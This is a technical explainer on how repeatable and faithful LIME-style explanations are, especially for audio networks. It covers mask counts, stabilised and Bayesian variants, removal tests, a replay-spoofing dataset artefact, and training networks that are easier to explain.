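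### Why TreeSHAP repeats itself exactly

TreeSHAP doesn't randomly sample masks, so two runs on the same tree, input and background data give identical values. With the interventional version, the values change if the analyst draws a new background sample. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored explanations of tree ensembles on a stability index, and LIME scored lower than exact Shapley values throughout.

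This advantage disappears when an analyst fits boosted trees to a network's outputs and runs TreeSHAP on the trees, because a new set of masks produces different trees and therefore different Shapley values.

### SLIME's repeat-run tests

Mishra and colleagues (2017) tested repeatability by explaining each excerpt five times with the same settings and counting the distinct components across the five top-three lists. The count is 3 if all five lists contain the same components, in any order, and 4 if one list differs by a single component.

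They ran the test on the singing voice CNN with 24 blocks per excerpt, using batches of 80 excerpts, five from each Jamendo test song. They repeated it for top-five lists. The count fell as the number of masks rose, but computing time grew in proportion to the number of masks. Each explanation took about five minutes with 10,000 masks on a 1.6 GHz processor. They judged 1,000 masks a good compromise.

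In 2020, Mishra and colleagues interpreted the 2017 results more strictly, as showing stable explanations from 5,000 masks upwards. For the retrained network, they repeated the test on 400 Jamendo excerpts, each divided into ten time segments, with nine settings from 1,000 to 70,000 masks. They recommended at least 50,000. Even with 50,000 masks, the median count was four, so the five lists for a typical excerpt did not all agree. Results were similar for another 500 excerpts from the RWC collection.

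The counts from the two studies are not directly comparable. If every run chose three components at random, five runs would produce an average of 11.7 distinct components when choosing from 24, and 8.3 when choosing from ten. The count also ignores how often each component appears. If all five runs agree on two components and choose between two others for the third, the count is 4 whether the runs split four to one or three to two.

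Many later studies instead use the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-three lists that differ in one component share two of four components, so their index is 0.5. With five runs, the average index over all pairs is 0.8 when one list differs from the other four in this way, and 0.7 when the runs split three to two.

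### Why 1,000 masks can be too few

Repeated explanations can differ because each uses a different random sample of masked copies. The network always gives the same output for the same copy. A linear surrogate overestimates the output on some copies and underestimates it on others, and each sample contains a different mixture of these errors. If the surrogate fitted every copy perfectly, a few masks would be enough for the explanations to agree.

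Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these errors and $N$ the number of masks. If each component is present in half the masks, independently of the others, and all masks count equally, the standard error of a weight is approximately

$$\text{SE}(w_i) \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the weight from one run and the weight from infinitely many masks. The 2 appears because a mask entry that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a standard deviation of one half. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, derive the corresponding formula for LIME with a proximity kernel. Very uneven kernel weights make the error larger because fewer copies then have much influence on the fit.

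Two segments are ranked by the difference between their weights, and the error in that difference is about √2 times the error in a single weight. The table assumes $\sigma = 0.2$ and two segments whose true weights are 0.10 and 0.11. The times assume the 2017 speed of about 0.03 seconds per mask, because the 2020 study reports no timings.

| Masks | Error of one weight | Error of the difference | Chance of the wrong order | Time |
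|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 29% | 30 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 4% | 5 minutes |
| 50,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 | Less than 0.01% | 25 minutes |

With 1,000 masks, the error is almost twice the gap of 0.01. If third place is between these two segments, the same one will rank third in all five runs only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, the count of distinct segments will be 4. With 50,000 masks, the gap is four times the error, so the order will almost certainly repeat.

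Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many masks. The number of components doesn't appear in the formula, so the number of segments alone doesn't explain why the retrained network needed more masks. The cause could be larger surrogate errors or closer weights, since neighbouring segments of a sustained note, for example, may well have similar weights. The recommendations also follow different standards, as 1,000 was a compromise with computing time and 50,000 was chosen for stability.

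*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's weights converge to a limit as the number of masks grows, but its guarantee is too loose for planning how many masks to use. The number of masks in the guarantee rises with the seventh power of the number of components, so doubling the components multiplies it by 128.

### Running every mask once

Ten segments have only 1,024 possible masks, so a program that draws 50,000 masks at random runs each one about 49 times on average. The counts differ by chance. Some masks may come up 35 times and others 63, and these differences make the weights vary between runs.

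Running the model once on each of the 1,024 masks removes the sampling error. This would take about half a minute at the 2017 speed, whereas random sampling takes 25 minutes and its result can still vary. The analyst then fits the surrogate with the same kernel as before and gets the result that random sampling would approach as the number of masks grew, provided that the regression has no penalty on large weights, or one scaled to match.

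Anyone explaining a network with ten components should evaluate every mask. Twelve components have 4,096 masks, which would take two minutes to evaluate. With 24 components, there are too many masks to evaluate them all in practice, so the analyst must either use fewer components or sample the masks.

### Adding masks until the order is clear

A fixed number of masks is too many for some inputs and too few for others. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, let the results decide. Their S-LIME is unrelated to the smoothed LIME of Gaudel and colleagues, which has the same abbreviation. It works as follows:

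1. Run the model on an initial set of masks, for example 1,000.
2. Select components one at a time with the lasso. At each step, find the two remaining components most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate has not yet explained.
3. Test whether the stronger one would probably still come first with a fresh set of masks.
4. If so, add it and continue. If not, calculate how many masks would settle the matter, generate them and start again.
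5. Stop testing once the required number exceeds a set maximum.

The comparison in step 3 has to allow for error in both the current sample and the hypothetical new one. If the two weights in the earlier example differed by 0.01 with 1,000 masks, the same kind of test at the 5% level would require about 17,000 masks.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang tested the method on a random forest of 500 trees that classifies breast tumours. They explained one case 20 times, with 1,000 masks per run for LIME and up to 10,000 for S-LIME. They also explained two predictions of a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. This network predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, giving 600 inputs. For these predictions, they allowed S-LIME up to 100,000 masks. The table shows the average Jaccard index.

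| Components listed | Forest: LIME | Forest: S-LIME | Network, first patient: LIME | Network, first patient: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The forest's top two features were nearly tied. All 20 LIME runs chose the same two but disagreed about which came first. A split of 15 runs to five would produce the index of 0.61.

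S-LIME could use ten to a hundred times as many masks as LIME, so the comparison doesn't show that it uses masks more efficiently. Its benefit is determining when it has used enough masks. The method needs a maximum number of masks because no number can separate components with equal weights. If it reaches that maximum, the explanation should report a tie, for example "segments 3 and 5, tied for third".

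### Reporting a margin of error

Slack and colleagues propose BayesLIME, which attaches an interval to each weight. It assigns probability distributions to the surrogate's weights and errors, then updates them using the network's outputs. A 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.14 means that, under the method's assumptions, the weight that an unlimited number of masks would give has a 95% chance of lying in that range. If the intervals of two segments overlap heavily, their ranking is uncertain.

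Slack and colleagues computed intervals for the explanation weights from 100 masks, then checked whether those intervals contained the weights computed from 10,000 masks. Across two random forests and two convolutional networks, they did so 91% to 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

BayesLIME also estimates how many more masks an explanation needs after a small first batch of $S$:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi \, (W/1.96)^2} - S$$

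Here $s^2$ is the surrogate's average squared error, weighted by the kernel, $\bar\pi$ is the average kernel weight, and $W$ is the desired margin on either side of a surrogate weight at 95% confidence. With 200 initial masks, equal kernel weights and errors of 0.2, reaching a margin of 0.01 takes about 5,900 more masks. Explaining images of the handwritten digit 4 took 200 to 5,000 masks for the widest margin tested and up to 20,000 for narrower ones.

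Given the same masks and kernel, BayesLIME produces the same weights as LIME, so its intervals show how unstable the weights are but don't make them more stable. To reduce the instability, Slack and colleagues add focused sampling, which is more likely to choose masks for which the current surrogate's predictions are least certain. On photographs of French bulldogs, their measure of explanation quality settled within a few hundred runs of the network with focused sampling, compared with over 1,000 with random masks.

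### Drawing masks close to the input

LIME draws masks without regard to distance and then gives the distant ones little weight. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) argues that this causes much of LIME's instability. If the squared distance is the number of removed components and the kernel width is 0.25, a copy lacking one component has a weight of about one ten-millionth. The usual regression also penalizes large coefficients, and with sample weights this small, the penalty affects the fit more than the data do. All the surrogate's coefficients end up near zero, and their order is largely random.

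GLIME-Binomial, one of the versions they propose, builds the kernel into the draw. It keeps each component with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and then counts every mask equally. With endless masks, it reaches the same surrogate as LIME. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of removing components, so it needs no fill but measures the effect of a different change.

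Tan and colleagues tested these methods on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. At a width of 0.25, LIME's top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, while both GLIME versions were stable with 200 to 400. Two lists of 20 patches chosen at random from an image with 40 would score about 0.33.

GLIME-Binomial may be stable at this width only because its masks are almost all identical. By the printed formula, it removes a component about once in nine million draws. A run with 400 masks of a 20-patch image makes 8,000 draws, so it would almost always consist of 400 copies of the complete image. A surrogate fitted to identical copies can be perfectly repeatable, but it contains no information about which patches matter. The software may scale distances differently, and at a width of 1 the problem disappears because the method keeps each component 73% of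 the time. An analyst should still check that the masks differ.

The diagnosis also depends on the distance measure. With the cosine distance that Praher and colleagues used at the same width, a copy missing half its blocks still has a weight of 0.25, so the weights stay well above zero.

OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances fidelity against stability, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. Zhou, Hooker and Wang object that this search doesn't make explanations more stable at a given width.

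### Deterministic variants

Fixing the random seed makes LIME produce the same explanation on every run because it draws the same sample of masks each time. The explanation still contains sampling error, but the analyst can no longer see it by comparing runs.

DLIME, by Zafar and Khan, uses real training examples instead of artificial copies. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the input and fits the surrogate to the model's outputs on the examples in it. Zhou, Hooker and Wang note that DLIME needs access to the training data and works poorly if few examples lie near the input. It is also harder to apply to sound, because it works on raw features rather than removable components. For the singing voice network, a surrogate would need 9,200 weights, one for each cell of the spectrogram, and a cluster of similar excerpts may be too small to determine them.

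*ITL-LIME* (2025) compares several of these methods on repeated runs and introduces its own, which also fits the surrogate to real examples. For a deep network on one of its datasets, the Jaccard index was 0.79 for LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 1 for ITL-LIME. DLIME also scored 1, but its surrogates had lower fidelity than ITL-LIME's. A method that draws nothing at random is expected to score 1, so fidelity is the more informative comparison between the two.

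### Stable explanations can be wrong

Repeatable explanations can still be wrong. A program that always listed segments 1, 2 and 3, whatever the recording, would pass every repeat-run test. Mishra and colleagues tried replacing removed segments with the lowest value in the excerpt. At 70,000 masks, explanations of ordinary songs were about as repeatable with this fill as with zeros, but on the spliced excerpts, explanations made with it identified all three known vocal segments only 7% of the time. Explanations made with different fills can also disagree with one another even when each is repeatable.

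Extra masks can't correct an unsuitable surrogate either. Slack and colleagues show that as the number of masks grows, the uncertainty in the weights shrinks to zero, but the linear surrogate's misfit remains. Of the two networks used earlier to compare surrogates, one output 0.9 only when both segments were present, and the other did so when at least one was. Otherwise, both output 0.1. A linear surrogate that counted all four masks equally gave every segment a weight of 0.4 for both networks. Repeating the explanation will always give these same weights, which don't show the difference between the networks.

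The more repeatable of two methods is also not necessarily the better one. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ordinary LIME with two versions that fill masked patches with generated image content. It measured how well the rankings of the top ten patches agreed across ten explanations of each of 100 images, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, and the other two scored 0.852 and 0.723. An analyst who chose a fill by repeatability alone would choose the ordinary one, whether or not the network gave meaningful predictions on its masked images.

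### Small changes to the recording

A listener would expect two nearly identical recordings with nearly identical predictions to have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by searching near an input $x$ for the altered input $x'$ that changes the explanation most, relative to the size of the alteration:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

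Here $e(x)$ is the list of weights that explains $x$, the double bars measure distance, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the alteration. A larger value means a more sensitive explanation. No particular value is ideal, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods.

They applied it to LIME and SHAP explanations of random forests, and to explanations from these and several other methods for a convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits. Slight noise in the digit images hardly changed the network's probabilities but sometimes changed the explanations dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive method, which they attribute to its use of a few large patches. Gradient-based methods were steadier overall but still sometimes unstable. An almost invisible change to one photograph of a dog moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet produced a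 very different saliency map.

For LIME, the measure reflects sampling error as well as sensitivity to the input. Suppose two runs on the same recording typically differ by 0.02. If the altered recording is only 0.001 away from the original, sampling error alone gives a ratio of 20, and a search for the largest ratio will tend to find such cases. Using every mask, or at least the same masks and boundaries for both recordings, avoids the problem.

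On the same measure, the BayesLIME results show that the Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP with focused sampling were 53% more stable on average than the ordinary versions. The Bayesian calculation doesn't change the weights themselves, so the improvement must come largely from the choice of masks.

The remaining sensitivity depends partly on the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on the sensitivity of C-LIME, a version of LIME that makes continuous changes to the input instead of removing parts. This limit is proportional to the model's steepest gradient and inversely proportional to the size of the changes, so halving the changes doubles the limit. A decision tree has jumps instead of gradients. When a small change moves an input across a threshold, the prediction can jump, and an exact TreeSHAP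 explanation should jump with it.

*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) found that explanations of audio deepfake detectors can change substantially while the predicted label stays the same. The paper studied methods other than LIME.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults in a singing detector needs to know whether the detector reacts to faint background noise, even if that makes the explanation change from one recording to the next. Someone who wants to learn which features of a voice generally matter needs an explanation that leaves such reactions out.

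## Checking whether the explanation shows what the network used

Repeated runs show only whether an explanation is stable. To find out whether the network used the highlighted parts, an analyst has to derive a prediction from the explanation and test it on the network. The table lists four ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a good result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
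| R² on masks left out of the fit | The surrogate predicts the network's outputs on masked copies | Whether those outputs reflect the sound or the fill |
| Removing highlighted parts and random parts | The highlighted parts affect the output more than most others do | Which property of those parts matters |
| Inputs whose cause is known | The method can find a cause of this kind | Whether it finds the causes of ordinary predictions |
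| A change to the data or model that the explanation predicts will matter | The highlighted cue affects the network on many inputs | Whether the change also altered something else |

### R² on masks left out of the fit

A surrogate can fit the masks it was trained on well by chance. With ten segments, a linear surrogate has ten weights and a constant, so it can usually match the outputs for 11 masks exactly, even if those outputs are random numbers. For random outputs, its R² on the $N$ masks used in the fit averages $10/(N-1)$, which is 0.20 for 50 masks and 0.01 for 1,000. Testing the surrogate on masks left out of the fit removes this advantage. This test matters most when the sample is small or the surrogate is a tree.

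Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, use a related measure, neighbourhood fidelity:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is the surrogate, and $N_x$ is the distribution from which the analyst draws altered copies of the input $x$. The measure is an average squared error, so lower is better. Some studies instead report point fidelity, the error on the original input alone. If the network's prediction for the original input is 0.9, a surrogate that outputs 0.9 for every mask has perfect point fidelity but gives no information about any segment. KernelSHAP's surrogate always has perfect point fidelity because it is constrained to match the network's output on the original input.

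A low R² on fresh masks is a good reason to distrust the weights of a LIME surrogate, but a high R² is a weaker reason to trust them, because it measures the surrogate's fit only on masked copies. In the earlier example of a network that treats noise as evidence against singing, R² was 1 and the explanation still ranked a guitar first.

### Removing highlighted parts and random parts

If the highlighted segments matter, removing them should lower the output more than removing other segments does. This comparison is needed because removing any three of ten segments may lower the output of a network that was not trained on inputs with gaps. There are only 120 ways to choose three segments from ten, so an analyst can try them all. If removing the three highlighted segments lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, and only one other set of three lowers it as much, then the highlighted segments are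 one of the two most influential sets.

This test is partly circular if it uses the same fill as the explanation, because the surrogate was fitted to copies masked in that way. A different fill makes the test more independent. For example, an analyst who filled masked segments with the excerpt's average to produce the explanation could fill them with instrumental passages from the same song for the test. The random segments should also be about as loud as the highlighted ones, or the test may only show that loud segments matter more than quiet ones.

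A correct explanation can fail a removal test when the input contains duplicated evidence. If either of two segments is enough for the network's prediction, removing one changes nothing, but keeping only that one would preserve the prediction. A network that needs both segments would lose its prediction in this second test. Running the test both ways therefore distinguishes these two networks, even when a linear surrogate gives them identical weights.

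A large drop in output also doesn't guarantee that an explanation identifies the right part of the input. In the benchmark by Bolaños and colleagues, the method with the largest drop for drum hits was the worst at locating them.

### A removal test for machine sounds

In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) applied a removal test to networks that detect machine faults from sound. These networks learn only from recordings of normal operation. The network summarizes a new recording as a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between that list and the lists for normal recordings.

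The data covered 14 types of machine, including fans, bearings and toy trains, with 200 test recordings for each. Buck and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into five equal bands, set one band at a time to zero and recorded how much the anomaly score rose or fell. They then averaged each explanation's relevance over each band. The Spearman correlation between average relevance and the size of the score change compares their rankings. It is 1 if the more relevant bands always produce the larger changes, and around 0 if there is no relationship.

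| Method | How it assigns relevance | Average correlation | Range over machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Masks one small patch at a time | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the responses of a convolutional layer | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

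Of the four methods, occlusion is the most similar to LIME, which the study did not test. Occlusion's lead comes partly from the design of the comparison, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge, because occlusion and the test both blank out parts of the spectrogram and measure the change. The ranking of the other three methods doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a clear-looking map can be a poor guide to the frequencies a network depends on.

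The paper describes its reference measurement in two ways, which limits what readers can conclude from the numbers. In one description, the network stays the same and only its input loses a frequency band. In the other, the researchers retrain the network without that band. A retrained network can learn to use other frequencies, so its results show whether the band is replaceable, not whether the original network used it.

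The p-values are also hard to interpret. SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.751 for valves has a p-value of 0.542, while its correlation of 0.090 for band saws has a p-value below 0.001. With equal numbers of recordings, the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value.

Finally, the study has no baseline that ranks the bands by energy. All four methods concentrated on low and middle frequencies, which usually contained the most energy. The lowest band also mattered most for detecting faults in the development data, where the area under the ROC curve fell from 73.5% to 63.0% without it. Ranking the bands by energy might therefore have scored well without any information about the network.

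A band can also influence the output without being useful. Removing the highest band raised accuracy on the development machines to 76.8%, but lowered it on the evaluation machines from 72% to 69%. A faithful explanation should highlight a band the network relies on, even if relying on it is a mistake.

### Inputs whose cause is known

Removal tests compare an explanation with how the network's output changes when parts of the input are removed. A stricter test uses inputs for which the researcher already knows what caused the output. Earlier examples include songs with voices spliced into known segments and "happy" speech with added coughs. Praher and colleagues instead tested LIME on errors. They paired excerpts with slightly altered versions that a listener would judge the same, but for which the singing voice network produced the opposite output. Only the alteration differs between the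 two versions, so it must have caused the change.

The network was a CNN trained on Jamendo, with an average error of 11.5% over five training runs. Praher and colleagues divided each spectrogram into 20 blocks (five time steps by four frequency ranges). They filled removed blocks with the average value, though filling them with zeros or the lowest value gave similar results. They used 8,192 masks per explanation, which a preliminary test had suggested was enough for stable results.

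Praher and colleagues began with an easy case, in which they drew visible shapes on spectrograms of music without singing until the network's answer changed to "singing". In the examples they show, LIME's top three blocks covered the drawings, and R² was fairly high. They point out that a researcher could have stopped there and concluded that LIME works.

The main experiments used the barely noticeable alterations. They included, from each of the 16 Jamendo test songs, ten excerpts whose prediction had changed from "singing" to "no singing" and ten whose prediction had changed the other way. The excerpts were chosen separately for alterations to the recording and to the spectrogram.

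An alteration usually covered the whole spectrogram, and its largest part wasn't necessarily the part that caused the error. The researchers therefore divided each alteration into the same 20 blocks as the explanation. They added only the parts in LIME's top three blocks to the unaltered excerpt and checked whether the network made the same error. They repeated this with all the blocks to which LIME gave positive weights, and with an equal number of blocks chosen by the size of the alteration in them. The table shows how often the error returned.

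| Alteration made to | Change of answer | LIME's top three | All positive LIME blocks | As many blocks, chosen by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | To "singing" | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| Recording | To "no singing" | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Spectrogram | To "singing" | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Spectrogram | To "no singing" | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Choosing by size did better than LIME's ranking in every row, and for almost every fixed number of blocks from one to 20. With LIME's ranking, nearly all 20 blocks were needed to reproduce the error close to 100% of the time. An ordinary user couldn't choose by size, because that requires knowing the alteration. A few well-chosen blocks could often reproduce the error, but LIME frequently failed to pick them. The study didn't test a random choice of blocks, so it doesn't show how much better LIME was than chance.

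In the next experiment, Praher and colleagues kept only the largest one, three or five blocks of each alteration and used the excerpts where these blocks alone changed the network's answer. They then had LIME select the same number of blocks. When one block was altered, LIME ranked it first in fewer than half of the excerpts overall, compared with the 5% expected from a random choice. When three or five were altered, it rarely found them all.

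As mentioned earlier, the R² values of right and wrong explanations overlapped too much on these single-block excerpts to tell the explanations apart.

### Could an unaltered block matter more?

One objection to this test is that the altered block may have changed the network's output without being the most important part of the input. Suppose the network outputs "singing" when the probability of singing is above 0.51. A guitar in one block adds 0.35 to that probability, an alteration in another block adds 0.20, and everything else adds 0.05.

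| | Guitar block | Altered block | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original excerpt | 0.35 | 0 | 0.40 | "No singing" |
| Altered excerpt | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.60 | "Singing" |

LIME gives the guitar a weight of 0.35 and the altered block 0.20. These weights exactly match the effect of removing each block, but the explanation fails the test because it ranks the guitar first. The guitar accounts for more of the final output, even though the alteration caused the answer to change.

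Masking can also hide the effect of an alteration. Suppose a block contains a voice that contributes 0.20 to a singing output of 0.60, and an alteration changes the block's contribution to −0.05. The output falls to 0.35. Masking the block removes the voice along with the alteration, so the output rises only to 0.40, and LIME gives the block a small weight of −0.05. Restoring the original block would raise the output by 0.25. This may be one reason why LIME did worse on changes to "no singing", though the study did not test it.

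The objection is therefore sound in principle, and keeping a single altered block doesn't answer it, because this shows that the block was enough to change the answer but not that removing it would have more effect than removing any other block. An analyst could settle this for each excerpt by running the network twice, once without the altered block and once without LIME's first choice. LIME's explanation is right about removal if removing its choice lowers support for the answer more, and wrong if it lowers support less. Praher and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their results don't show which explanations were right about removal. Some explanations in the "wrong" group may have been, which would also make the R² values of the two groups overlap more.

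The result is still discouraging for a developer who wants to know why a network detected singing in an instrumental passage, because LIME often highlighted parts that did not cause the mistake. In the example above, explaining both versions with the same masks and subtracting the weights would leave 0 for the guitar and 0.20 for the altered block. But a developer usually has only the misclassified excerpt, with no second version to compare it with.

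### How an explanation exposed a fault in a dataset

The strongest check is to use an explanation to predict how a change to the data or the model will affect the network, and then make that change. Researchers did this with a detector meant to distinguish replayed recordings from genuine speech. Some banks and call centres verify customers by their voices, and an impostor may try to fool them by playing a recording of the customer.

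*Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-based Replay Spoofing Detection System* (Chettri, Mishra and colleagues, 2018) used SLIME to investigate what a convolutional detector had learned from ASVspoof 2017, a public dataset for detecting replayed speech. The detector had an equal error rate of 7.6% on the development recordings and 10.6% on the evaluation recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects the same share of genuine speech as it accepts of replayed speech.

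The network received four seconds of sound, which was divided into ten segments of 400 ms. For the three replayed recordings that the network classified most confidently, the first segment had weights of 0.34 to 0.51 and the last had weights of 0.12 to 0.27. The other eight segments had weights between −0.04 and 0.04.

They then explained every recording that the network had classified correctly with more than 70% confidence. For all 5,016 replayed recordings in this group, the top segment was the first or the last. Explanations by frequency band showed no similar pattern, so the fault would have been easy to miss if they had used only frequency bands.

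A real sign of replay, such as the sound of a loudspeaker, should affect the whole recording. Chettri and colleagues listened to the first 400 ms of 50 replayed recordings and noticed that most began without silence. In 36 of them, they also heard tones like those of a telephone keypad. The last segment probably mattered because the program repeats short recordings to fill four seconds, so the opening can recur near the end.

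If the network relied on these segments, changing them should change its output. The researchers replaced the first and last 400 ms of correctly detected replays with the opening of a genuine recording. The error rate rose to 34.1% on the development set and 29.8% on the evaluation set. They also cut the beginnings off replays that the network had missed, so that speech started within the first 400 ms. This lowered the error rate to 5.9% and 7.8%. Both changes had the predicted effect, but replacing two middle segments as well would have been a useful control.

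SLIME had shown where the evidence was but not what it was, so Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, listened to and visually inspected all the training and development recordings. In the training set, 60% of genuine recordings began with at least 300 ms of silence, noise or other non-speech, while 69% of replayed ones had speech within the first 300 ms. A click came at the start of 36% of the genuine recordings and 2% of the replayed ones. The tones occurred in 46% of the replayed recordings and in none of the genuine ones. The makers of the dataset had joined recordings together with tones between them, replayed the result and cut it apart again, which left tones in some of the replayed recordings.

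The tones seemed to be the obvious cause. To test each suspected cause separately, the researchers removed it from development recordings that a network of the same design had classified correctly.

| Part removed | Recordings altered | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 ms of replayed speech with a tone | 136 | 3 (2%) |
| First 100 ms of genuine speech with a click | 177 | 34 (19%) |
| Everything before and after genuine speech | 701 | 334 (48%) |

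The tones had little effect. Trimming the sound around the speech had by far the largest effect, raising the share of genuine speech that the network rejected by 44 percentage points on the development set and 40 on the evaluation set. For four other detectors, including three that were not neural networks, the share rose by 10 to 33 points. The fault therefore lay mainly in the dataset, and different kinds of model had learned to exploit it.

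Trimmed recordings also differ from the ones the network was trained on, which could account for part of the increase. Retraining on trimmed speech avoids this problem, and the retrained network had an error rate of 14.6% on trimmed evaluation recordings, compared with 10.7% for the original network on untrimmed ones. The difference of about four percentage points roughly estimates how much the original network had gained from sound outside the speech. Some of that gain may have been legitimate, because background noise can contain traces of the room where someone replayed a recording.

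### What an explanation rules out

Each of these checks uses information beyond the explanation itself. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why such information is needed, based on how much an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced a prediction.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models considered possible in advance, $f$ the actual model and $x_0$ the input. The prediction leaves one set of candidates, and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ reduces it to another:

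$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

An explanation is trivial if it rules out nothing. For example, "the output is 0.9 because the network computed 0.9" is trivial, even though it is true, stable and specific to the input. A plausible story that someone invents without looking at the model is also trivial.

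Ruling out a few candidates is not enough for an explanation to count as informative. The remaining set must also be less complex, which Günther and colleagues measure by Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

The $x_i$ are $n$ random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The quantity is high if, for almost any random pattern of signs, the set contains some model whose outputs follow the pattern. An informative explanation leaves a set of models that fits random patterns less well.

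Suppose the explanation is the gradient at $x_0$. If the model is known to be linear, the gradient is informative because, together with the prediction, it determines the model. If the model is known to be a decision tree with three levels of splits, the gradient is uninformative because it is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at $x_0$, which leaves the complexity of the set of possible trees unchanged. The gradient is also uninformative if the model may be linear with tiny, steep ripples added, because it could describe only the nearest ripple.

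The paper reaches similar conclusions about Shapley values. They are uninformative if the model may be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. This applies even to exact values, so computing them precisely with TreeSHAP doesn't guarantee that they are informative about a deep tree.

The theorems about gradients do not transfer directly to LIME on sound. The paper treats LIME as an approximation of the gradient, which suits tiny changes to an input, but SLIME removes whole segments, so its weights depend on outputs for inputs far from the original. Still, a small example shows that the same kind of limit applies. Suppose an input has two components and the network outputs 0.9 when both are present. A linear surrogate that counts all four masks equally gives each component a weight of 0.4. The output with neither component must then be 0.1, and the outputs with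 either component alone must be equal, but they could take any value from 0 to 1.

Reporting R² as well narrows this down. If R² is 1, the shared output must be 0.5, and if R² is 0.67, it must be either 0.1 or 0.9. Those last two values are the outputs of the two networks compared earlier, one that needs both components and one that needs only one of them. Running the network once with a single component present would show which of the two it is.

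Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of arbitrary complex models fail for mathematical reasons, not for lack of the right method. Their results depend on assuming little about the model, and a trained network may behave far more regularly than the strangest function it could represent. They propose that developers supply the missing information by disclosing that a model is simple or robust, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. A high R² on fresh masks is a weaker, statistical version of such a guarantee.

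### Training a network that is easier to explain

A developer who controls the training can also make the network simpler near its inputs. Plumb and colleagues propose a method called ExpO, short for Explanation-based Optimization, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_i) + \gamma\, \mathcal{R}(f, x_i)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error on training example $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty $\mathcal{R}$. To compute the penalty, the program draws random points near $x_i$, runs the network on them, fits a linear surrogate to the outputs and takes the surrogate's average squared error. Training adjusts the network to reduce both errors. The network can still behave differently in different regions, as long as a linear function describes it well around each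 input.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets and one on deaths in hospital. On the regression datasets, the penalty improved their measures of fidelity and stability by at least about 25%, and often by more than 50%. They calculated these measures on test data, so the benefit extended beyond the training examples. Prediction error fell on three of the datasets and stayed similar on the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), reports that a version of the method improved stability on images of handwritten digits by orders of magnitude.

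Explanations of the ExpO network could also be shorter. For one house in a housing-price dataset, LIME gave non-zero weights to all 11 features when explaining an ordinary network but to only seven when explaining the ExpO network. In a user study, participants had to use explanations to change a model's prediction. They found this easier with the ExpO network and preferred it.

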